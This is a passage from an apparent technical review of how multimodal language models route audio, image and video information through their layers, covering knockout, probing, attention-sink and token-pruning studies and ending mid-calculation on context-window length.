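Questions that are safe for an adult but risky for a child, such as how to fix a broken lamp, illustrate the takeover. When the speaker adds either "I'm six years old" or "I'm thirty years old", the hidden states for the two versions diverge at layer 7 and are furthest apart around layer 14. When a child and an adult ask the same question without stating their age, the states grow more alike over the same layers. In those layers, only an age stated in words drives the hidden states apart.

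Other measurements of Qwen2.5-Omni show a less steep decline. The speaking-style probes of Koduru and colleagues, which also averaged over audio positions, lost only about seven points through the language model. Their clips came from real speakers, and styles such as whispering and laughing are easy to recognize. Yang and colleagues used synthetic voices and only 100 clips per category, which is few for a probe with thousands of inputs. Either the properties probed or the amount of training data could explain the difference.

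*VocalGrad* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2026) suggests that the way sound reaches the answer may depend on which property of the sound is involved. The study used short speech clips in which one feature, such as loudness, pitch or background noise, increased or decreased over time, and asked people and five models which way it changed. People were right 94.4% of the time, while the best model, Kimi-Audio, was right 51.8% of the time, barely above chance. Linear probes could still detect changes in loudness and noise through the language model's layers, but the models did not use this information in their answers. Other changes became harder to detect in deeper layers.

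Yang and colleagues then tested their map by fine-tuning only certain layers of each model to adapt its responses to the speaker. GPT-4.1 scored each response 1 if it suited the speaker's voice, 0 if it was generic and −1 if it suited the wrong kind of speaker. A model that treats everyone as an adult averages about 0 on the age questions.

| Layers allowed to change | Qwen2.5-Omni, age | Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion | Kimi-Audio, age | Kimi-Audio, emotion |
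|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 0.925 | 0.348 | 0.920 | 0.460 |
| 7–14 | 0.930 | 0.368 | 0.700 | 0.310 |
| 0–14 | 0.960 | 0.460 | 0.915 | 0.623 |
| 15–27 | 0.745 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| 20–27 | 0.575 | −0.080 | −0.040 | −0.240 |

Training the early and middle layers worked best, as the map predicts. In Kimi-Audio, training only the layers from 15 onward didn't help, which suggests that the cues were no longer available to those layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, however, training layers 20 to 27 alone raised the age score to 0.575. Those layers can't adapt to a child's voice unless some trace of it reaches them, so the near-chance probe results understate what survives in that model. The trace could be at the audio positions, in a form that the small probes missed, or at text positions that had absorbed it earlier. For emotion, training the late layers failed in both models.

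## Do images take the same route as sound?

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, information from an image mostly takes the route that Zhang and colleagues found for sound. It moves first to the question tokens, then from them to the answer position. When a model describes a scene in its own words, it seems to draw on the picture and the sound more directly, and its description tends to follow the picture if the two disagree.

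### The two-step route in vision-language models

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind *Direct or Mediated?*, used attention knockout to establish the route for images. According to *From Senses to Decisions*, they found that image and text come together in the early to middle layers, and that visual information reaches the prediction only through the language tokens. *Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) found the same route for video.

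This is the mediated route again. If the picture shows a red bus and the question is "What color is the bus?", the words "color" and "bus" pick up the information that the bus is red, and the last position gets it from those words.

Yu and Lee studied the same process by probing the last position. They showed LLaVA-1.5 photographs of dogs, asked each time whether the image shows an animal, and trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the breed. Then they kept the probes fixed and changed the question in one of three ways. They replaced "show" with "feature", replaced "animal" with "plane" (so that the right answer became "no"), or asked for 1 or 0 instead of yes or no. If a change lowers a probe's accuracy, the state at that layer depends on what they changed.

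In the first four layers, rewording the question made little difference. In the middle layers it mattered a great deal, and replacing the verb lowered accuracy by about 40% at layer 13. Later, accuracy recovered for questions that kept the answer "yes" but stayed low for the question about a plane. With the 1-or-0 format, accuracy rose between layers 12 and 15 and then fell. Yu and Lee interpret this as four stages:

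| Stage | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in the image | Layers 1–4 | Layer 1 |
| Combining it with the wording | Layers 5–11 | Layers 2–10 |
| Deciding on the answer | Layers 12–15 | Layers 10–20 |
| Preparing the output | Layers 16–32 | Layers 21–28 |

LLaVA-Next showed nearly the same stages as LLaVA-1.5, despite having more image tokens and different training data. Yu and Lee conclude that the architecture of the underlying language model determines the depth of each stage. That is plausible, but Qwen2-VL differs from the LLaVA models in more than its architecture, and the study compared only three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

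The probes also don't fully justify the names of the stages. A probe trained on one wording may fail on another because the state has shifted, even if the state still contains the breed. The steady scores in layers 1 to 4 may only mean that the wording hasn't yet affected the last position much. Yu and Lee's results fit the two-step route, but because they blocked nothing, the results don't show whether the breed came through the question or directly from the image.

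### Measuring how vision becomes language

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, ask how much the image positions and the question positions each reveal about the answer. At every layer of LLaVA-1.5 they average the hidden states over the image positions to get $X_V$ and over the question positions to get $X_L$. They then split the information that the two averages carry about the answer $Y$ into four parts:

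$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

$R$ is information available from either average alone. $U_V$ is available only from the image positions, and $U_L$ only from the question positions. $S$, the synergy, is available only from both together. For example, the image positions might encode that the left cup is red and the right one green, while the question positions encode that the question is about the left cup. Both are needed to work out that the answer is "red".

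On six kinds of question about photographs, $U_V$ was highest in the first layers and then declined. $U_L$ rose steeply from about layer 19 and made up 82% of the total at the last layer, while $U_V$ made up about 6%. LLaVA-1.6 gave almost the same result. The label "language-unique" can mislead because it refers to where information is, not where it came from. Information that a bus is red counts as language once it has moved from the image into the word "bus". Wu and colleagues therefore describe the process as translating visual evidence into language.

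The order agrees with the knockout results, but the quantities are hard to believe. For questions that compare attributes, the method assigns 24.5 bits to the question positions, enough to single out one answer among about 24 million. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values, which depend on averaging, compression and the assumption that the transformed states follow a Gaussian distribution. They state that synergy stays below 2%, but in their table for the last layer it ranges from about 2.5% to 11% of the total, depending on the task.

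Wu and colleagues tested the account by blocking the question from the image in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6. They predicted that $U_V$, $S$ and the total would all rise, because visual information would stay trapped at the image positions and the model would have to compensate. All three rose in only two of the six tasks. In the task with the strongest response, choosing how two objects relate, $U_L$ also rose, from 21.5 to 23.1 bits. If visual information had reached the question mainly through the blocked connection, one would expect the question positions to carry less information about the answer without it. Wu and colleagues explain the rise as inefficient compensation in the late layers. Checking whether the answers got worse would be a more direct test, but their measure doesn't cover that.

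The depth of the transfer also varies. In Shi's experiments, Qwen3-VL-8B still used information from an image of a printed page well past the middle layers, perhaps because reading a passage takes more layers than recognizing a bus.

### Sound and pictures in the same layers

When an audio model and a vision model process tokens differently, the cause could be the kind of input or any other difference between the models. Audio-visual models avoid much of this problem because both kinds of token pass through the same layers. *From Senses to Decisions* uses the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Omni and Video-SALMONN2 Plus, and gives the most detail for the smaller Qwen model, which has 36 layers.

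These models cut a video into short time windows. Each window's image tokens come first, then its audio tokens, and the question follows the whole video. The main benchmark, AV-SpeakerBench, asks four-way multiple-choice questions that connect what is seen with what is heard. One asks which words a man in a blue shirt speaks right before putting on a red jacket, so the model has to find the moment in the images and then identify the words from the audio. Other questions use the audio to identify the moment and ask about something visible. The team used about 2,000 questions, in eight tasks that they grouped into five categories.

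They blocked one connection at a time over seven consecutive layers and measured the relative change in the probability of the chosen letter:

$$\Delta p = \frac{p_{\text{knockout}} - p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{base}}}$$

If the probability drops from 0.60 to 0.54, $\Delta p$ is −10%. Windows of one or three layers gave small, noisy drops because the information could get through in neighboring layers, while windows of eleven layers made the location less precise.

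The team ran the knockouts only on questions that the model had answered correctly. The model's accuracy on the benchmark is 42%, and guessing gives 25%. If it guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know, nearly half of its correct answers are lucky guesses. These probably dilute the measured effects, so the model may depend more on the blocked connections than the curves show.

Blocking the last position from both the sound and the video changed almost nothing. Blocking the question from both caused large drops in the middle layers, and blocking the last position from the question caused drops in the late layers. This order held in all four models, and on two other benchmarks for the small Qwen model. So in these models, sound and pictures take the same route when the task is multiple choice.

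This result is cleaner than the one for audio-only models in *Direct or Mediated?*, because the team treats the last position of the prompt separately from the question. An effect on the question therefore can't come from the last position reading the sound directly. The narrow window is a limitation in both studies.

The question positions also don't contribute equally. In most categories, audio-visual information reaches the letter of the correct option both directly and through the rest of the question, then passes from that letter to the last position. Chen and colleagues likewise found that copying states at the option words restored some answers in audio-only models. The result may not fully extend to open questions, which have no options where this information could collect.

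### Which sense contributes depends on the question

How much each kind of token contributes depends on the task. Questions about what someone said, or whether a particular person spoke, drew on both sound and video, while questions about visible actions drew mainly on video. Audio contributed little on VideoMME, a benchmark whose selected questions can be answered from the picture alone, even though the soundtrack was present. The contribution also depends on how much video the model gets. On speech recognition, blocking the question's access to the video caused a drop of about 10%, which shrank to 4.2% when the team halved the frame rate.

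The model drew primarily on video for questions about who speaks most quietly, fastest or at the highest pitch, which doesn't fit this matching of sense to task. The team explains that the options name people by their appearance ("the man with glasses"), so the model has to match voices to faces. But it would still have to compare the voices, so the sound should also contribute strongly. The model may have picked people by how they looked, or guessed. Running the same questions with the sound muted would help show whether it used the voices.

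The two kinds of token differ more clearly in how they interact before their information reaches the question. Blocking attention between video frames hurt performance in almost every category, while blocking it between audio segments had minimal effect. The team suggests this is likely because the audio encoder has already let the segments exchange information, whereas the video tokens depend on the language model to connect one moment with the next. If so, the difference comes from the encoders and has little to do with sound itself. Gemma 4 12B would be a good test because it has no separate audio encoder. If the explanation is right, blocking attention between its audio tokens should hurt performance substantially.

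Sound and video also exchange information in the early to middle layers, mostly from video to audio, and this exchange matters most for questions that require precise timing. The team attributes the direction to token order. Video comes first within each window, so an audio token can attend to the matching frame but not the other way round. Reversing the order would show whether the direction reverses too, although a model trained on one order might handle the other badly.

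### Several clips and images in one prompt

The route changes when a prompt contains separate images and recordings. *From Senses to Decisions* tests this with AV-Odyssey, in which a model must match a reference image or recording to one of four candidates in the other modality. The most common layout gives the candidates first (such as four pictures of instruments), then the question (which one matches the sound), the reference (the sound) and the answer options.

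Here the evidence collects in the reference instead of the question. In the middle layers, the candidates exchange information, and both they and the question feed into the reference, which the last position reads in the late layers. Blocking the last position from the candidates or the question has a negligible effect.

When the reference is a recording, the audio tokens collect information about the four pictures and the written question, which come before them in this layout. Audio positions therefore shouldn't be assumed to represent the sound alone. The mediated route doesn't depend on text, because causal attention lets later tokens of any kind gather information from earlier ones. In an ordinary prompt, those later tokens are the words of the question.

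In a second, parallel path, the letter of the correct option takes information mainly from the correct candidate in the middle layers, and the last position takes information from the option letters in the late layers. Blocking the last position from the correct letter lowered the probability of the right answer, while blocking it from the wrong letters raised that probability, so the wrong options compete with the right one until the end.

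In this setting, the small Qwen model matched an animal's sound to one of four pictures 61% of the time, but a picture to one of four animal sounds only 38% of the time. For vehicles, the scores were 47% and 23%. For birds, however, matching a picture to a sound was slightly easier (34%) than matching a sound to a picture (29%). Telling several recordings apart may be harder than telling several pictures apart, as the joined clips in *Direct or Mediated?* also suggest, but these tests have only about 100 questions in each direction, too few to settle it.

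### When the picture contradicts the sound

In most videos the sound matches the picture, so a model can describe the sound from the picture alone. For example, a video of a bird with its beak open probably contains birdsong. Selvakumar and colleagues removed this shortcut by swapping soundtracks. They took clips from AudioCaps, which includes human-written descriptions of the sounds, and compared those descriptions with captions of the videos. An algorithm then paired each video with a soundtrack that had little to do with it. They kept the 250 least similar pairs, along with 250 unaltered clips.

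The researchers asked Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to describe what it saw and heard. A second language model scored the description from 0 to 1 against the reference captions, separately for sound and video. These scores correlated well with human ratings (0.82 for sound and 0.73 for video). The score for sound was 60% on the unaltered clips and 23% on the swapped ones.

In one swapped clip, a helicopter flies over a city while the soundtrack contains a crying baby and a child speaking. When asked what it heard, the model described the sound of a helicopter as "clear and distinct", though it also mentioned a child speaking.

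Selvakumar and colleagues argue that the model had the right information but failed to use it. They took the top word from the logit lens at each audio position and had the judge rate how well these words covered the reference sounds. On the swapped clips, the words scored 61.4%, compared with 23% for the written descriptions. The gap also appeared in MiniCPM-o 2.6 (75.4% against 22.1%) and VideoLLaMA 2.1 (59.9% against 34.1%).

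These figures probably overstate the gap, because the two scores measure different things. The judge is instructed to deduct points from a written description for sounds that aren't in the clip. The lens score measures recall, so a long list of decoded words can score well if it includes the right ones. Rating the decoded words against the captions of another clip would show how much of the 61.4% comes from the length of the list.

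The knockout evidence is stronger. Selvakumar and colleagues blocked the words that the model was generating from attending to the sound or to the video, over nine consecutive layers, and asked separately for what it saw and what it heard. On unaltered clips, no block had much effect (at most about 10%), presumably because either sense could stand in for the other. The swapped clips gave larger effects:

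| Question | Block the sound | Block the video |
|---|---|---|
| What do you see? | No loss | Up to about 40% worse in the last layers |
| What do you hear? | Up to about 50% worse in the last layers | About 50% better in the last layers |

So the picture interferes with descriptions of the sound, but not the reverse. Blocking the video in the last layers brought back much of the sound missing from the descriptions. The percentages are relative, so a gain of half would raise a score of 23% to only about 35%, but the knockout used a different prompt and the starting point may have been higher. With the same block, VideoLLaMA 2.1 improved drastically and MiniCPM-o 2.6 more modestly.

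They suspect that the preference for vision comes from training, because many audio-visual models start from a vision-language model or learn mostly from visual examples. To test this, they gave Qwen2.5-VL, the corresponding vision-language model, the same video without sound and the words Qwen2.5-Omni had written so far, then checked how highly it ranked the next word Qwen2.5-Omni wrote. Of the words describing sounds, 66% were Qwen2.5-VL's first choice and 85% were among its top three.

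This comparison covered both unaltered and swapped clips. On an unaltered clip of a helicopter, "helicopter" is the right word for both models, so their agreement doesn't show that the audio-visual model ignored the sound. Results for the swapped clips alone would be better evidence. The explanation is still reasonable, and a model trained from the start on clips with conflicting sound would test it better.

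### Where sound and picture come together

The two studies seem to contradict each other. *From Senses to Decisions* locates the integration of sound and video in the middle layers, while Selvakumar and colleagues find it in the deep ones. Both used Qwen2.5-Omni-3B as their main model, so a difference between models can't be the reason. Almost everything else about the experiments differs:

| | *From Senses to Decisions* | Selvakumar and colleagues |
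|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose one of four letters | Write a description |
| Clips | Original soundtrack | Original and swapped soundtracks |
| Positions cut off from the sound or video | The question, the options and the last prompt position | Only the words the model generates |
| Layers per block | 7 | 9 |
| Measure | Probability of the chosen letter | A judge model's score |
| Where the blocks do most damage | Middle layers, between video or sound and the question | Gradually from layer 15, most in the last layers |

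*From Senses to Decisions* offers an explanation for the late effects. In the last five layers, the answer position attends heavily to video, but much of that attention goes to attention sinks, which pass on little information. When the team blocked every text position from attending to sound and video in those layers, accuracy on AV-SpeakerBench was 42.5%, compared with 42.2% without the block. The apparent late integration in the captioning study might therefore be attention to sinks.

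That explanation fits the attention weights but not the captioning knockouts. If the late layers attended only to sinks in the video, blocking that attention shouldn't make descriptions of the picture 40% worse, and blocking attention to the sound in the same layers shouldn't damage only the descriptions of sound. These sense-specific effects suggest that the late layers move real content from the sound and the video to the generated words.

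The task probably explains more of the disagreement, a possibility *From Senses to Decisions* also raises. A multiple-choice question specifies what to look for before the model answers, and the options give it places to collect the evidence. Only one letter of the output matters. The prompt "describe what you hear" gives far less guidance, and the model has to produce dozens of words about different parts of the clip, so it makes sense for it to go back to the recording for each new word. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar contrast between transcribing and answering questions in audio-only models.

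The override also seems to depend on the task. Selvakumar and colleagues report accuracies on AVHBench, a benchmark that asks targeted questions about individual sounds while showing misleading video. Models scored 75.6% with the video and 73.0% without it, so the video did no harm on average. The researchers take this to mean that the benchmark isn't adversarial enough. It could equally mean that naming a particular sound in the question keeps the picture from misleading the model, whereas an open request for a description lets the model draw its words from the picture.

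The studies also use "integration" for different events. In the multiple-choice study, it includes sound and video exchanging information with each other and passing it to the question. The captioning study measures when generated words take in information from either one. In the same clip, sound and video could mix in the middle layers, and the words of a description could still draw on them in layers near the end. Selvakumar and colleagues never blocked the prompt from the sound, so information could also reach the description through the prompt. This might partly explain why blocking the sound lowered the scores on swapped clips by only half.

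In their logit lens results, the decoded words for sounds appear mainly in the last five layers, where blocking the sound and video made no difference to multiple-choice answers. The model must therefore answer those questions from earlier states, which the lens can't decode into words. Shi found much the same for printed pages. A readable word at an audio position is evidence that the model has registered the sound, but in multiple choice it appears too late for the answer to rely on it.

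The evidence so far suggests that models use the same tokens differently depending on the task, with multiple-choice answers relying on the middle layers and free descriptions also drawing on late ones. A direct test would give one model both tasks with the same swapped clips. For the helicopter video, the multiple-choice question could ask which sound is audible and include "a helicopter" and "a crying baby" among the options. Blocking the question, the last prompt position and the generated words separately, with the same window size, would show whether the route changes with the task and whether the model still favors the picture over the sound when the correct answer is among the options.

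## Does attention to audio fade with depth as attention to images does?

In 2024, researchers found that LLaVA-1.5 gives its image tokens very little attention after the second layer, and that they could delete half of them there with almost no loss in performance. Audio tokens still receive a good deal of attention at that depth. What happens to them in deeper layers is less clear, partly because studies measure attention from different positions, and partly because attention weights don't reliably show what a model uses.

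### Image tokens after layer 2

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 1,000 images with questions or requests for captions. (They are not the Chen, Huang and Lee of the patching study.) For each token the model wrote, they recorded how it divided its attention among the system prompt, the image, the user's instruction and the output so far. They then computed two quantities for every layer $\ell$:

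$$\lambda_{\text{img}}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{q\,\in\,\text{output}}\ \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{image}} a^{(\ell)}(q,i), \qquad \epsilon_{\text{img}}^{(\ell)} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{img}}^{(\ell)}}{\text{number of image tokens}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the total attention the image receives, and $\epsilon$ is the attention per image token. In the first two layers, an average image token receives half as much attention as an average system-prompt token. Over the other 30 layers, it receives only 0.21% as much. Image tokens make up 64% of the input, but the system prompt receives 85% of all attention in those layers.

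The 0.21% compares the attention to one image token with the attention to one system-prompt token, so it is not the whole image's share of attention. If the system prompt has about 35 tokens, the 576 image tokens together still receive about 3% of the attention.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the early layers collect the relevant image content in a few "anchor" tokens outside the image, and that later layers read those instead. They based their pruning method, FastV, on this idea. After a chosen layer, it ranks the image tokens by the attention they receive and deletes the lowest-ranked ones. The scores below are averages over two captioning and two question-answering benchmarks for LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the last column, they deleted tokens at random before the language model ran.

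| Image tokens deleted | FastV, after layer 2 | At random, before layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| 50% | 69.7 | 69.0 |
| 75% | 67.1 | 49.1 |
| 90% | 55.2 | 40.4 |

FastV performs well at 50% pruning while cutting computation by about 45%. But deleting a random half of the image tokens before they reach the model lowers the score by less than one point. Much of the reduction in computation is therefore possible because the image has more tokens than these tasks need, whatever happens to attention at layer 2.

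Nearly all of the 18-point gap in the 75% row comes from one captioning benchmark, Nocaps, where random deletion lowered the score to 27.2. On the other, Flickr30k, the two methods scored 61.4 and 63.6. The row is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the first two layers do something important with the full image. Another test isolated the effect of ranking tokens by attention by deleting a random half of the image tokens after layer 2 instead of the least-attended half. Accuracy on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs, was 78.2% with random deletion and 78.4% with FastV.

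### What later work made of FastV

Several later studies found that choosing image tokens by their attention at layer 2 is biased. *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) counted the tokens that FastV kept over 8,910 questions and found that it favored those near the end of the image sequence. Random selection and pooling (averaging neighboring tokens) spread the kept tokens evenly over the picture, which the paper argues may be why they sometimes beat more elaborate methods.

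*Beyond Text-Visual Attention* (2024) had reported the same bias toward later tokens and found that keeping tokens from the center of the picture worked better. Image tokens usually run row by row, so later tokens are lower in the picture. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) shows that FastV favors the lower part of square images and often keeps the blank padding around the edges of portrait and landscape images. Even without that bias, the tokens that get the most attention might all show the same thing, and *FP-Prune* (2026) notes that choosing tokens by attention can miss complementary parts of the picture.

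*STAR* (2025) reports that deleting image tokens in the middle layers works better than deleting them after layer 2, especially when deleting a large share. The knockout results for images support this, because they locate much of the transfer from image to question in the middle layers. The attention measurement in LLaVA is still valid, but it doesn't show that the model has stopped using the image by layer 2.

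### Speech, images and video in the same model

Park and colleagues gave Qwen3-Omni 100 spoken passages, 100 images and 100 videos, each with a question, and measured what share of the text positions' attention went to the audio, image or video tokens. At layer 2, the share was 16.2% for audio, 3.6% for images and 3.9% for video. Audio had the largest share at each of the first eight layers.

Token counts could explain part of this, since a group with more tokens has more chances to receive attention. Dividing each share by the median token count (1,170 for audio, 286 for images and 1,728 for video) gives about 0.014% per token for audio, 0.013% for images and 0.002% for video. Token count therefore can't explain the gap between audio and video, but it could account for most of the gap between audio and still images. The materials also differ, since the recordings are reading-comprehension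 passages and the images come from academic exam questions.

To remove these differences, Park and colleagues gave the models the same 40 passages as speech, as a picture of a printed page, and as ordinary text. They kept the question and system prompt the same and cut the page and the text to match the first 90 seconds of speech.

| Model | Form of the passage | Median tokens | Attention share at layer 2 | Share per token | Right answers out of 40 |
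|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | Speech | 1,170 | 10.2% | 0.0087% | 32 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Page | 1,080 | 4.4% | 0.0041% | 31 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Text | 318 | 25.9% | 0.0806% | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Speech | 2,250 | 23.2% | 0.0103% | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Page | 1,426 | 10.8% | 0.0077% | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Text | 318 | 25.0% | 0.0780% | 30 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | Speech | 1,125 | 11.7% | 0.0104% | 30 |
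| Phi-4-multimodal | Page | 1,792 | 10.6% | 0.0059% | 31 |

Speech received 2.3 times as much attention as the page in Qwen3-Omni and 2.1 times as much in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. It received more than the page on every passage in both models. In Qwen3-Omni, speech and the page have almost the same number of tokens, so almost all of the gap comes from higher attention per token. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, part of the gap comes from speech having over 50% more tokens.

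Phi-4 gives weaker support. Its total shares are nearly equal, a ratio of 1.1, and speech leads clearly only per token, by 1.8 times. This model also runs separate sets of added weights for speech and for images, so the comparison there isn't quite between two inputs to the same network. (The 10.2% for speech in Qwen3-Omni can't be compared with the earlier 16.2%, because the two tests used different prompts.)

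All three models answered about equally well from the speech and from the page, so twice the attention at layer 2 didn't lead to better answers. The page's small share of attention at layer 2 may mean that the models haven't used it yet. Shi found that in Qwen3-VL-8B, a related model, answers draw on a printed page mainly between layers 14 and 30.

Speech also gets less attention per token than written text, by a factor of 9.2 in Qwen3-Omni and 7.5 in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Part of this gap is expected, because a passage takes several times as many tokens in speech as in text.

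### Which tokens get the attention

A share says how much attention the audio gets as a whole. To prune, one also needs to know which audio tokens get it, and whether the order at layer 2 already resembles the final one. Park and colleagues ranked the tokens by the attention that the model's answer had given them up to layer 2, ranked them again by the attention over all 48 layers, and compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation:

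$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between token $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of tokens. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Suppose a clip has five tokens:

| Token | Rank over all layers | Rank at layer 2 | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so $\rho$ is 1 − 72/120, or 0.4. Someone who keeps the top two tokens at layer 2 will keep B and C and delete A, the token that ends up with the most attention.

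In Qwen3-Omni, the correlation at layer 2 was 0.39 for audio, 0.39 for video and 0.46 for images, so by this measure images are only slightly more settled than audio. The difference was larger in Phi-4, at 0.44 for audio and 0.68 for images, but that test used only 20 items of each kind and gave the model different tasks, transcribing the audio and answering questions about the images.

Park and colleagues conclude that cutting image or video tokens at layer 2 is fairly safe, even if their ranking has not settled by then, because these tokens receive little attention. This is not true of audio tokens, so their pruning method, Triage, ranks audio tokens before the language model runs.

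Their check on different questions suggests that much of this attention has little to do with the question. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, they took the quarter of audio tokens that the last eight prompt positions attended to most, and compared these sets across different questions about the same passage. The overlap (shared tokens divided by all tokens in either set) was 0.71, versus 0.14 for random sets of that size. Some tokens attract attention whatever the question, so a high attention rank is weak evidence that a token contains the answer.

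### Deeper layers

The speech-and-page test covers only layer 2, so evidence about later layers has to come from other studies. In *AudioTETRIS*, Sajid, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren (2026) report that when Qwen2-Audio processes recordings of read speech, attention from audio tokens to other audio tokens falls from 76.91% in the early layers to 46.73% in the middle layers and 40.60% in the late ones. This decline isn't directly comparable to the one in LLaVA, because Chen and colleagues measured attention from the words the model writes.

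Audio tokens can't attend to the question that follows them, so the attention they withdraw from one another must go to the few tokens before the recording, such as the system prompt. This looks more like an attention sink growing at the start of the prompt than the model making less use of the audio.

Sajid and colleagues also measured attention from text to audio, which is closer to what was measured in LLaVA, and found that it rises with depth. Using 150 utterances, they located the layer where text positions begin to give audio a larger share of their attention than audio positions do. This happens at layer 15 in Qwen2-Audio, layer 13 in Phi-4 and layer 18 in Audio Flamingo 3. The crossover depends on attention from both text and audio positions, so it doesn't mark a peak in the use of sound. Still, in all three models, text positions attend to the audio more in the middle layers than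 at the start.

The pattern reverses when a model also receives video. Selvakumar and colleagues measured attention from the words that audio-visual models generate when asked to describe a clip. These words' attention to audio is 40–50% of the total in layers 0 to 5 and almost zero afterwards, while their attention to video rises to 20–40% in layers 15 to 30. The written prompt receives at least 60% in every layer, although it has the fewest tokens.

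In that setting, attention to audio fades with depth, while attention to video doesn't. But the sound still plays a part after layer 5, since in their knockouts on mismatched soundtracks, the generated words depended on it most in the last layers. Average attention can be low even when a connection matters. For example, if one attention head in thirty gives all of its attention to the sound and the others give none, the average is only about 3%.

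*Pay More Attention To Audio* (2025) finds that audio-language models without video attend much more to text than to audio in their middle layers. This is consistent with the rise that Sajid and colleagues report, because audio's share of attention can grow and still be smaller than text's.

### Attention that carries little information

A position's attention weights sum to 1, so a head must assign weight even when no earlier token is relevant. In many models, that weight goes to a few tokens called attention sinks. As the sinks' share grows, less attention is left for the other tokens. Suppose that at layer 2 a text position gives 10% of its attention to a sink, 54% to other text and 36% to audio, and at layer 20 it gives 80% to the sink, 12% to other text and 8% to audio. The audio share has dropped, but the ratio of other text to audio is still 3 to 2.

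Something like this probably happens in LLaVA-1.5, where the system prompt receives 85% of the attention in the deep layers although it contains almost no information about the task. But the model depends on sinks to absorb the surplus attention. When Chen and colleagues deleted the first half of the system prompt, the Nocaps score dropped from about 100 to 17.5, and on two benchmarks the model stopped giving valid answers.

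Sinks can also increase attention to images. In *From Senses to Decisions*, the last prompt position of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B attends mostly to text through most of the 36 layers, and its attention to sound and video fades. At layer 31, attention to video jumps and stays high to the end. The paper traces the jump to a small set of video tokens, generally the first token of a frame. Their hidden states have much larger norms than those of other tokens, with extreme values in the same few dimensions as the sink in the system prompt. That text sink is present by layer 15, while the video sinks are absent at layer 30 and present at layer 31.

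Blocking video alone, or only the last position, leaves accuracy on AV-SpeakerBench as steady as blocking both senses for all text:

| Blocked in the last five layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.24% |
| Last position from video | 42.24% |
| All text positions from video | 42.31% |
| All text positions from video and audio | 42.52% |

The rise to 42.52% is too small to show that the late attention was harmful. So for multiple-choice questions, a sharp increase in attention to video carries no information needed to answer them.

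The test is less informative about audio, which was already receiving little attention in those layers, and it covers only single-letter answers. Sinks also can't readily explain the attention to video that Selvakumar and colleagues found during captioning. That attention builds up from layer 15, but in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the main model in both studies, the video sinks don't appear before layer 31.

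### What fades, and for which positions

These results answer different questions, depending on which positions do the attending:

| Study and model | Attention from | Attention to | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Generated words | Images | Drops sharply after layer 2 |
| Sajid and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio | Audio tokens | Audio | Falls from 77% to 41% |
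| Sajid and colleagues, three audio models | Text positions | Audio | Rises into the middle layers |
| Selvakumar and colleagues, captioning | Generated words | Audio | 40–50% up to layer 5, then near zero |
| Selvakumar and colleagues, captioning | Generated words | Video | Rises to 20–40% in layers 15–30 |
| *From Senses to Decisions*, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Last prompt position | Audio and video | Fades, then video jumps at layer 31 |

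The evidence supports an early drop in attention from generated words to images in LLaVA-1.5, much of it probably due to the system prompt's growing share of attention. In Qwen3-Omni, attention to images is already low at layer 2. Neither result means that the image is useless after that. Attention to video rises in the middle layers during captioning and at the very end in multiple choice, where attention sinks cause the rise, so "decay" doesn't describe it.

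It is fairly certain that text positions still attend substantially to audio at layer 2, where the same models attend much less to images. After that, whether attention to audio rises or falls seems to depend on what other inputs the model receives. In models that receive only sound and text, attention from text to audio grows into the middle layers. When a video is present, attention from the generated words shifts to the video and the prompt, and the share going to audio collapses. These results come from different models and tasks, though, and either difference could explain the contrast.

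Nobody has yet compared attention to speech and images across all the layers of a model, using the same measure and matched material. The passages that Park and colleagues used would suit this comparison well. One could record attention to the speech and to the page image at all 48 layers of Qwen3-Omni, excluding attention sinks and keeping the question positions separate from the generated words. Adding a silent video to the spoken version would show whether competition alone makes audio's share of attention collapse.

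## How many audio tokens can be removed, compared with image tokens?

An audio-language model can usually answer multiple-choice questions about a recording with a quarter of its audio tokens, but it needs far more to transcribe the recording accurately. Audio-visual models still work after even deeper cuts to their video tokens, though researchers have tested those cuts only on question answering, not on any task as exacting as transcription.

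Token pruning, which removes tokens before or inside the language model, relies on two kinds of redundancy. Some tokens are redundant from the start because they cover silence or add little information beyond their neighbors. Others matter in the early layers but become redundant once their information has moved to the text positions.

Removing tokens before the first layer speeds up every layer and frees space in the context window, the maximum number of positions the model can handle. Removing them at a later layer speeds up only the layers after it and frees no space in the context window, because the tokens have already taken up their positions.

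Qwen2.5-Omni-3B shows how much the context window matters. *AudioMarathon* (2025), a benchmark of long recordings, lists the Qwen2.5-Omni models at 25 audio tokens a second, and the window has 32,768 positions:

$$\frac{32{,}768}{25} \approx 1{,}311 \text{ seconds} \approx 21.8 \text{ minutes}, \qquad 21.8 \times 2.86 \approx 62 \text{ minutes}$$

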